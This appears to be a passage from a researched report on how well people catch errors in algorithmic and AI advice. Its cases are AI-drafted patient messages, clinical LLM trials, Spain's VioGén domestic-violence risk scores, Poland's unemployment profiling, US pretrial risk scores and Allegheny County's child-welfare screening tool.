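The figure for written cases covers only the physicians who received planted errors. The table doesn't reliably rank the professions or the tools, because the researchers chose the errors or the cases, and obvious errors are easier to catch than subtle ones. But in most of these settings, people who knew they were in a study let through more than half of the wrong advice.

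### Drafts that nobody uses

Clinicians at work often avoid the problem by not using the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined logs from 75 healthcare staff at a large New York health system, covering more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff clicked "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the times they were shown a draft. The rate rose from 12% to about 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the model.

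Early pilots elsewhere found similar rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three American projects in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of drafts. In one of them, use rose to 35.8% in a later phase that included nurses. Clinicians at that site sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That is far below the 35% to 45% of physicians who sent each faulty draft unedited in Biro's simulation, but the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, including those clinicians never used. If clinicians at the site used 17.5% of drafts overall, they sent about one in seven of those almost unchanged.

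*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports higher use among 100 physicians followed for 16 weeks at a large academic hospital in a non-English setting. The physicians chose the draft for 58% of their replies, but kept a substantial part of its text in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. Some of the gap between this hospital and New York may therefore come from physicians who opened the draft and then wrote most of the reply themselves.

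A busy clinician may ignore a draft because it is too long or has the wrong tone, without considering whether it is accurate. Reviewing a draft also adds an estimated 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone, according to the New York researchers quoted in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Staff who used a draft responded only slightly faster, taking a median of 331 seconds against 355 for those who wrote from scratch. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that a 2026 Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages found that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save.

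The New York logs can't show which of these happened. The researchers could not be certain whether staff had read the drafts they left unused. The logs also did not record whether each draft was right, so the override rate of about 80% can't be used to work out how many errors staff noticed.

There were probably plenty of errors to notice, at least in drafts of that generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that a physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafts from live use at Stanford, but the researchers had deliberately included many drafts that error-detecting software had flagged. The software flagged only about 22% of the wider sample. Even if every flagged draft the physician checked was faulty, roughly 30% of all drafts would have contained an error by that physician's standard.

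Many of these departed from how the clinic works and may not have endangered anyone. But in a 2024 oncology experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, physicians judged that about 7% of AI replies to 100 invented messages posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Leaving drafts unused can keep many errors from reaching patients, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that clinicians choose drafts without regard to whether they are right, and that they catch a third of the errors in the drafts they use, as Biro's physicians did. At the New York rate of use, about 13% of wrong drafts would reach a patient uncorrected, compared with about 67% in Biro's simulation, which asked physicians to work from the drafts. The New York catch rate would be 87% by the definition used here, though staff would have noticed only a few of the errors.

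That protection would weaken if the drafts became more popular. At the academic hospital's 58% rate of use, 39% of wrong drafts would get through under the same assumptions, even if staff checked them just as carefully. Total harm could still fall if better drafts contained fewer errors. But a health system that measures success by how many drafts its staff use would be discouraging them from leaving drafts unused, which is the main way wrong drafts are stopped.

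Health systems could measure how often clinicians catch errors in AI drafts instead of relying on these assumptions. The Stanford archive contains the patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply for 146,681 exchanges. Chen and colleagues had the physician grade the drafts. Checking whether the errors in the faulty drafts remained in the replies clinicians sent would give a catch rate from ordinary work.

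### Better results with AI, and good advice unused

Some trials show little sign that doctors defer to AI too readily. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional references, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

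The physicians would have done much better if they had copied the answers from the model's solo attempt. The gap may reflect under-reliance, or the physicians may never have received such good answers. The researchers refined the instructions for the solo attempt over several rounds, while the physicians wrote their own. The overall scores can't separate physicians who rejected good advice from those who got worse advice because they asked for it badly. The scores also can't give a catch rate, because they don't show which of the model's answers to the physicians were wrong.

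Doctors gained more in a trial of AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient's records, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists in inherited heart disease then graded both assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and found important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

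The general cardiologists reported that AMIE produced a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. In one case, it described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging reports, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. The researchers conclude that cardiologists overseeing the system usually identify hallucinations.

But the researchers learned about the hallucinations from the same cardiologists who were meant to catch them. A cardiologist who believed an invented finding would not have reported it, so the trial can't show what share of hallucinations were caught. The blinded grades are more reassuring. Specialists noticed a significant error of some kind in about 14 of the 107 assisted assessments, compared with 26 of the unassisted ones, so any hallucinations that slipped through did less damage overall than AMIE's help prevented.

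The strongest evidence of benefit comes from actual patient care. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that emerged between screenings, some of which the readers had presumably missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000).

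This is compatible with the poor results from Nottingham. The researchers there assembled a set of cases in which the tool had missed 14 of 40 cancers. A tool that misses a smaller share can help radiologists find more cancers overall while making them worse at finding the ones it misses. A woman with one of those cancers could be worse off than without the tool, even though women as a group would be better off. MASAI measured the total effect and did not show how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes.

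Routine use of AI may also weaken the skill doctors need to check its advice. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some or all of the decline.

Another trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for copying in real consultations. It compared physicians' notes from consultations supported by a chatbot called PreA with notes from consultations without it. A classifier could not tell the two sets of notes apart much better than chance, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers see this as compelling evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's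 assessments. However, copying would be hard to detect if PreA's assessments closely resembled what the physicians would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when PreA was wrong.

### From simulations to real patients

Doctors may catch more wrong suggestions in practice than in the experiments, because simulations leave out things that could make a doctor more careful. A doctor who knows the patient may notice that a suggestion doesn't fit, and can call, examine or see the patient again. A dangerous mistake can also hurt a real patient and lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, whereas Biro's physicians were replying to invented patients.

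Workload could have the opposite effect. Participants in a study have time set aside for it, while Hu and colleagues note that clinicians often answer patient messages outside normal working hours. Serious errors are also probably rarer in practice than in an experiment, which could make clinicians less alert. Biro and colleagues suggest that even the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

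Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, and usage logs alone don't show it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots almost always had to edit drafts before sending them. That is encouraging, but an edit may leave the error in place, as in Biro's simulation. Researchers would have to combine the logs with an independent judgement of each draft to show whether the edits corrected its errors.

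Researchers have done something like this for older medical software that reads electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis about a quarter of the time, which implies a catch rate of about 75%, higher than in any of the simulations above.

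The task may explain much of the difference. A trained doctor can read the tracing directly, whereas checking a drafted reply can mean searching a patient's records for something the draft omits. Even so, the errors doctors missed led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10% of the cases. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, and these patients had no irregular heartbeat to justify the risk.

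## Risk scores that officials seldom change: Spain's police and Poland's job centres

Spanish police get a risk score when a woman reports violence by a partner or ex-partner, and Polish job centres got one for unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. Officials in both countries could change the result but seldom did. These scores are harder to check than software's reading of an electrocardiogram, because a doctor can look at the tracing, while a risk score forecasts something that may never happen.

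### How VioGén sets a woman's protection

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman, looks at any other evidence, and marks each of 35 risk indicators, such as weapons, jealousy and threats of suicide, as present or absent. According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, the software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present. The total puts the woman at one of five levels of risk: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

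The risk level determines what the police do next. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls, according to The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024). Higher levels can bring patrols near the woman's home, a place in a shelter and monitoring of the man's movements. At the extreme level, police guard the woman around the clock. They reassess extreme cases within 72 hours, high ones within 7 days, medium ones every 30 days and low ones every 60.

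Few women reach the upper levels. In 2021, 45% of active cases were at the negligible level, 42% at low, 12% at medium and less than 1% at high or extreme. The developers set the cut-offs for an earlier version partly to match the number of women at each level to the resources available. A low level therefore reflects how many women the police can protect as well as how much danger a woman is in.

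Officers can raise the level but cannot lower it. A 2014 study found that they kept the software's level in 95% of cases, and officials gave The New York Times about the same figure ten years later. Raising a level creates work for the officer's own force. A commander in Seville told the newspaper that about 20 new cases arrive there every day, and a police union said some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims each.

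### The case of Lobna Hemid

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. That day he had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband left custody the next day. Seven weeks later, he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

Much seems to have gone wrong before VioGén produced a score. Neighbours had heard Hemid's screams, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but The New York Times found that the police had interviewed neither. The police wrote in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. They have not released the completed questionnaire, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers were wrong or the formula gave too little weight to correct ones. If the answers were incomplete, an officer could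 not have found the problem by comparing them with the score.

The rating may also have discouraged others from helping. Hemid won a restraining order a few days after the attack, but family and friends said that her husband largely ignored it and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law said that when he asked her assigned public lawyer for help, he was told the police would do nothing because the score was low.

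Judges can act as a later check, because they can order protection whatever the score. In 2016, a judge refused a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, who lived near Seville, citing her score of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. But another judge, quoted in BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, said she sometimes grants orders to women whom VioGén rates at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger to women it rates at medium or high risk. Nobody has systematically studied how much the scores influence judges or police.

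### What the homicide figures show

By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose these women's scores, so The New York Times used a judicial agency's reports, which gave the scores of 98 women killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) at negligible or low risk.

VioGén's score seems to contain some information about who is in mortal danger, even though 55 of the 98 women killed had a negligible or low rating. Those two levels accounted for 83% of active cases in 2024, so random assignment in the same proportions would have given about 81 of the 98 women one of those ratings. On these figures, women rated at medium risk or above were nearly four times as likely to be killed as the others, even though they got more protection.

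A smaller set of figures is less favourable to VioGén. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a leaked judicial document about 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attackers. Fourteen of them had a low or "non-specific" rating. About 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels in 2015, so assigning ratings at random in the same proportions would have done about as well. Fifteen deaths are too few for a firm conclusion. Both comparisons are also rough, because they compare the scores of women who died with a snapshot of active cases, whose levels may have changed since the women first went to the police.

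VioGén's main purpose is to predict repeat violence, which is far more common than homicide. In a 2017 study, the ministry's own researchers estimated its area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, at between 0.658 and 0.8. This means that if one woman is attacked again and another is not, the software gives the first a higher score about 66% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

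Even with a good score, some women rated at the lower levels would be killed. The ministry counts 814,000 reported victims since 2007, about 0.03% of whom were killed after an assessment. If the 98 women are typical and the lower levels have always held 83% of cases, about one woman in 4,900 at those levels was killed. An officer who raised ratings at random would have to raise thousands to include one woman who would be killed. Officers who investigate well should do much better, but could not be expected to identify every such woman.

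A death after a low score therefore does not prove that the score was wrong, or that an officer should have changed it. For measuring a catch rate, it makes more sense to count a score as wrong if the evidence police had, or could easily have obtained, supported a higher level. Hemid's rating may well have been wrong in this sense. Nobody has published how many of the other 54 were.

The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped reduce violence against women. It may have helped, but policing and the courts could have improved for other reasons over the same period. The fall also doesn't show how well officers check the scores.

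### The Eticas audit and later versions

Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit in 2018. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas and a foundation for survivors of domestic violence examined VioGén from the outside. They interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some women had come to the police straight after an attack and struggled to recall past events. One had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. The interviews are good evidence that scores can rest on poor information, but they don't show how often this happens, because Eticas recruited the women through a survivors' network.

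The audit also used public records of 126 women killed after reporting violence. These records listed protection orders but not VioGén scores. Eticas therefore counted a "false negative" whenever a woman had reported violence and had no protection, even though a judge might have refused an order. Its online summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives a figure of 71 murdered women who had reported violence but did not get a risk level that brings police protection. That figure cannot be taken as a count of low VioGén scores.

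Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence, told the BBC that the audit could not be interpreted properly because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. That is a fair criticism of the audit's numbers, but the ministry could have answered it by providing the data.

Eticas concludes from the 95% agreement rate that officers are "delegating their agency" to the system. They may be, but they might often have chosen the same risk level without the software. Officers who think a score is too high also count as agreeing, because they have no way to lower it. The 2014 study also predates the current questionnaire, which came into use in March 2019.

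The 2019 version added a separate calculation of homicide risk, which can automatically raise a woman's level. It can also flag her case to judges and prosecutors as needing special attention, and it identifies children at risk. López-Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled. The software now makes some of the increases that used to depend on an officer.

Serious failures have continued. In January 2025, a woman named Lina reported her ex-partner to police in Benalmádena, on Spain's south coast, and VioGén rated her risk as medium. Police were due to check on her within 30 days. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested her ex-partner. After her death, the BBC reported that the ministry would soon abolish the negligible risk level. The change would protect women better only if those who would have been rated negligible got more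 help.

### What would show whether officers check the scores

The ministry could learn much more from its own records by comparing, for each case, the software's level with the officer's final level, the protection the woman received and any later attack. Later attacks alone would be misleading, because when an officer raises a woman's level and nobody attacks her, the extra protection may have prevented an attack, or she may never have been in danger.

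Specialists could avoid this problem by re-examining a random sample of files without seeing the score, the officer's decision or what happened later. They would re-interview the woman or look for missing evidence where possible, then judge which risk level the evidence supported. Of the scores they judged too low, the catch rate would be the share that officers had raised far enough.

To find out how much the score influences officers, the ministry could ask them to record their own estimate of the risk level before they see VioGén's. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The New York Times, recommends this order for decisions made with AI. Nobody would lose protection if police always applied the higher of the two levels, whereas a conventional control group would be hard to justify if it meant withholding protection from some women. The ministry would learn how often officers noticed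 a danger that VioGén missed, and how often they dropped their own higher estimate after seeing the score.

### Three profiles for the unemployed

Poland's labour ministry introduced a profiling system in 2014 to decide which kinds of help an unemployed person could receive. The software used the answers to 24 questions to estimate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. Eight answers, such as age and education, were already on file, and a counsellor at the job centre entered the other 16. The software then proposed one of three profiles, which the counsellor could change.

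*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes what each profile meant for the person. The shares below come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

| Profile | Estimated job prospects | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Best | A limited range, including grants to start a business; more if the job centre saw a need | 2% |
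| II | Average | The widest range, including training and work placements | 65% |
| III | Worst | No regular services, only special programmes that job centres rarely ran | 33% |

The people the software rated hardest to employ were thus eligible for the least help. The shares changed over time, and *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) puts the average for profile II higher, at about 80%.

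Official figures from the system's early period show that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. The later *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the share of changed profiles below 4%. If 5% of profiles were wrong, changing 0.58% of all profiles could have corrected at most 12% of the errors. Changing close to 4% could have corrected up to nearly 80%, so the higher figure reveals little about how many errors counsellors missed.

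The low override rate does not mean that the profiles were accurate. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the software used unreliable data and a formula based on prior assumptions rather than the results of analysis. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry had tuned the formula to place about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A person's profile could therefore depend on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, much as a Spanish woman's risk level depends partly on police resources.

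### Why counsellors left the profiles alone

Accepting a profile was easier than changing it. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed the proposed profile. Writing one took time, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded every change.

Counsellors also had little time to form their own opinion. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, according to ministry records, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of the questions. If so, the profile was based partly on guesses, and the counsellor had learned little that could have contradicted it.

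The ministry justified profiling by presenting the software as objective and the judgement of frontline staff as subjective, which may have weakened counsellors' professional standing. Counsellors who rejected a profile were using the judgement that the ministry wanted to standardise. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to overrule the software even though they were critical of it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits, but that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped what counsellors did.

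Some counsellors influenced the result without formally overruling it. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people whom employers would reject for lack of an address. The same counsellor ticked "lack of job-search skills" for people with poor hygiene. Niklas reports that some counsellors adjusted the profile to suit the person's expectations, while many others accepted the profile the computer produced. Choosing answers to produce a desired profile would not count as an override, so the 0.58% understates counsellors' influence.

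This influence did not always help the unemployed person. Officials also dealt with homelessness by making sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the score, which left them with almost no support. Some unemployed people wanted that profile. According to Flaszyńska, the questions eventually circulated online, and some people chose their answers so that the job centre would lose interest in them. Many had registered mainly for the health insurance that came with being officially unemployed.

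People who wanted a better profile would have found it hard to correct a mistake. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the questionnaire or the possible answers, and some did not know which profile they had. People could ask for a new assessment, but the law gave them no separate right to appeal the profile.

### How profiling ended

According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, campaigned against the system and persuaded the country's human rights commissioner to challenge it in court. *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), a judgment of Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation. The system therefore lost its legal basis because of how the state had made the rules,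 not because counsellors had failed to check the results. The judges gave the state 12 months to respond and rejected the commissioner's other main argument, that the lack of a separate appeal was unconstitutional.

Many job centres were unhappy with profiling too. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 of them, 44.6% said it did not help them direct support better, and 87.8% thought the law had assigned the wrong kinds of help to the profiles. Parliament abolished profiling in 2019, and from 15 June that year job centres could offer any unemployed person any kind of help the employment law provided for.

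The ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and, according to Flaszyńska, left the scoring formula unchanged. Counsellors no longer had to calculate a score, and a low score no longer disqualified anyone from any form of help. The formula had been powerful mainly because the law attached consequences to the score.

### Similar roles, different stakes

Spanish officers and Polish counsellors both supplied much of the information behind the score, and both had the authority to change the result. Polish counsellors agreed with the result more often, in over 99% of cases in the early figures, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Spanish officers can change a level in only one direction.

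A Polish counsellor who accepted a wrong profile could deprive someone of a training course or a work placement, and perhaps a job. In Spain, an officer who accepts a wrong risk level can leave a woman without protection from a man who goes on to kill her. The Polish errors are probably harder to count, because people who never got a place on a course can't know whether it would have led to work. A killing usually leads to a police investigation, and sometimes to a lawsuit against the state, like the one González Escarraman's family won in 2020.

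The time available to correct a mistake also differed. An unemployed person with the wrong profile could lose months of support but still benefit from a new assessment. VioGén's regular reassessments can come too late. Low-risk cases were reassessed after 60 days when Hemid died, about 50 days after her first assessment. Lina died before the end of her 30-day reassessment interval.

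## Risk scores that officials often overrule: American courts and child welfare

American judges overrule risk scores far more often than Spanish police or Polish counsellors did. In some courts, they reject recommendations to release someone more often than they follow them. These courts are the clearest evidence that officials do not always rubber-stamp advice, but a judge who often overrules scores may still follow one that is wrong.

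### What a judge does with a pretrial score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant before trial without payment, require cash bail for release, or sometimes order detention. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

Dozens of jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026) that the PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags some defendants as likely to commit a violent crime. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation. The judge may accept, modify or ignore this recommendation, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*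 (2020), which describes a trial of the PSA in Wisconsin.

The recommendation combines a forecast with a policy about how much risk is acceptable, so a judge may overrule it because the forecast seems wrong, or because the judge accepts the forecast but tolerates less risk. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people working in pretrial services and courts across eight jurisdictions, notes that the pretrial officers who administer these tools can override them too. The judge may therefore see a result that an officer has already changed.

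### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. From March 2011, its formula gave up to 24 points. According to the Minneapolis Fed, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median Kentucky judge overruled this default about two thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the law's initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them.

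The recommendations still influenced judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared defendants below the 14-point cut-off, who began to receive a recommendation of leniency in June 2011, with those above it, who did not. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50% more common for the first group. Some of that increase may have come from judges who only looked at the scores once the law required it, though Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in cases near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

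A recommendation can have a large influence on judges even if they often overrule it. Suppose a tool recommends against money bail for 100 defendants, and judges spare 35 of them but would have spared only 25 without the recommendation. The recommendation has increased the number spared by 40%, although judges overruled it in 65 cases.

Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, which supports this explanation because judges can have learned little from those people's scores.

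The Intercept describes a 2019 finding, from an earlier paper by Albright, that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that Albright's paper traced the widening racial gap partly to such overrides and partly to judges in whiter counties, who followed the recommendations more often. The second pattern could produce a statewide gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. In both cases, people with the same score received the same recommendation, but the effects were unequal because judges could reject it.

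Virginia uses its risk score at sentencing to recommend some offenders for diversion, an alternative to incarceration. The state adopted the score statewide in 2002 after a pilot in the late 1990s, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge diverted only about 40% of the people recommended for it, and that the overall diversion rate barely changed, from 34% to 33%. The score could still have changed which offenders were diverted. Judges also consider how much punishment an offender deserves, so a judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may agree entirely with the forecast.

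### A randomised trial in Utah

None of these figures shows what the same judges would have done without a score. Imai and colleagues tested this in four Utah counties by randomly choosing which defendants' files included the PSA. They analyzed 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. Judges decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and whatever criminal records they chose to look up. In about half the cases, they also saw the PSA and its recommendation.

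The researchers calculated the recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so the published counts show how often judges agreed with it by coincidence.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Judge set cash bail despite a recommendation to release | 80% | 72% |
| Judge released without a recommendation to release | 15% | 16% |

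Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation departed from it in just over half of all cases, usually to be harsher. Seeing it made judges somewhat more lenient when it recommended release, and made almost no difference otherwise. The 48% agreement rate exaggerates the recommendation's influence, because judges who never saw it matched it nearly as often.

The trial doesn't directly show whether these overrides were mistakes. Among defendants whose judges saw a PSA recommendation for release, 14.8% of those given cash bail were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released. The judges may have picked out slightly riskier people, but about 85% of those given bail against the PSA's recommendation were not arrested for a new crime in that time.

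Some of those people may have stayed out of trouble only because they were in jail for part of the time. Others might have been no danger if released. Imai and colleagues call the first group "preventable" and the second "safe", and also allow for a third group, whom cash bail makes more likely to offend. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, because each defendant receives only one decision.

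The researchers instead estimated how well judges did with and without the PSA under different assumptions about how harmful crime and cash bail are. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better. Given the same data, someone who considers a few weeks in jail a minor harm could reasonably prefer the judges who didn't see the PSA.

### Whether judges overrule the right scores

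In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether judges' overrides made bail decisions more accurate. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to introduce a pretrial score. Judges there often overruled the score, releasing some defendants it recommended detaining and detaining others it recommended releasing.

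Judges who release more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested, so comparing judges directly would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a hypothetical policy that released the same share of defendants but chose them strictly by score. A judge could do better than this policy only by identifying risky defendants more accurately than the algorithm, since being stricter or more lenient overall would give no advantage.

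The researchers could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. To estimate this, they relied on the court's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would detain, so their cases show how such defendants tend to behave. The researchers then extrapolated to defendants whom even lenient judges would have detained. The results were similar when they changed the extrapolation method or the definition of misconduct.

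On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule.

The better and worse judges overruled the score about equally often, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the number of overrides would not have shown which judges were good at this. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also tended to overreact to recent events. After hearing the case of someone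 arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, without any detectable improvement in accuracy.

These findings apply to one city and one measure of success, though the measure is reasonable because bail law there, in principle, lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Most of the overrides in this court were clearly not catching errors in any useful sense, and requiring judges to override more often could have made their decisions worse.

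### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone phones the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to estimate the chance that each child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. It shows the screener a score from 1 to 20 based on that estimate.

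The tool marks a case as a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher. A screener can still decide against investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the data used to calculate the scores, such as a family's history with public services. As a result, some of the scores that screeners saw were too high or too low, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their analysis covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate.

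This comes close to measuring a catch rate in real work. Researchers could not ethically plant errors in real reports of child abuse, but the fault had a similar effect. The screeners did not know about it, and the later recalculation identified the wrong scores independently of their decisions.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They could therefore tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent, even though rejecting a flag meant going to a supervisor.

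The 43% is only a rough measure of how well screeners recognised mistaken flags, and it may be too low. A family whose correct score was just below the threshold could still need an investigation, and screeners investigated about 45% of all reports. Some of the 57% were therefore probably good decisions.

They did especially well when the score was too low, the more dangerous error for a child. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They investigated cases that should have been marked as mandatory about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. After the tool's introduction they investigated 71% of such cases overall, which implies that they investigated roughly seven in ten of the high-risk families whose displayed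 scores were too low.

The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated cases in the 11 to 15 range, the county opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners used the scores without following them blindly. Their decisions changed when the tool arrived, which would not have happened if they had resisted its errors simply by ignoring it. Before August 2016, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, compared with 71% afterwards. They also investigated fewer low-risk cases once they had the tool. It is unclear why the tool raised the investigation rate for high-risk cases so much when the particular score on the screen seemed to matter so little for them. The tool may have made screeners look harder at the records in general.

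Several features of the job probably helped. Screeners heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. Explanations could have exposed the fault sooner, but they might also have discouraged screeners from looking at the original records.

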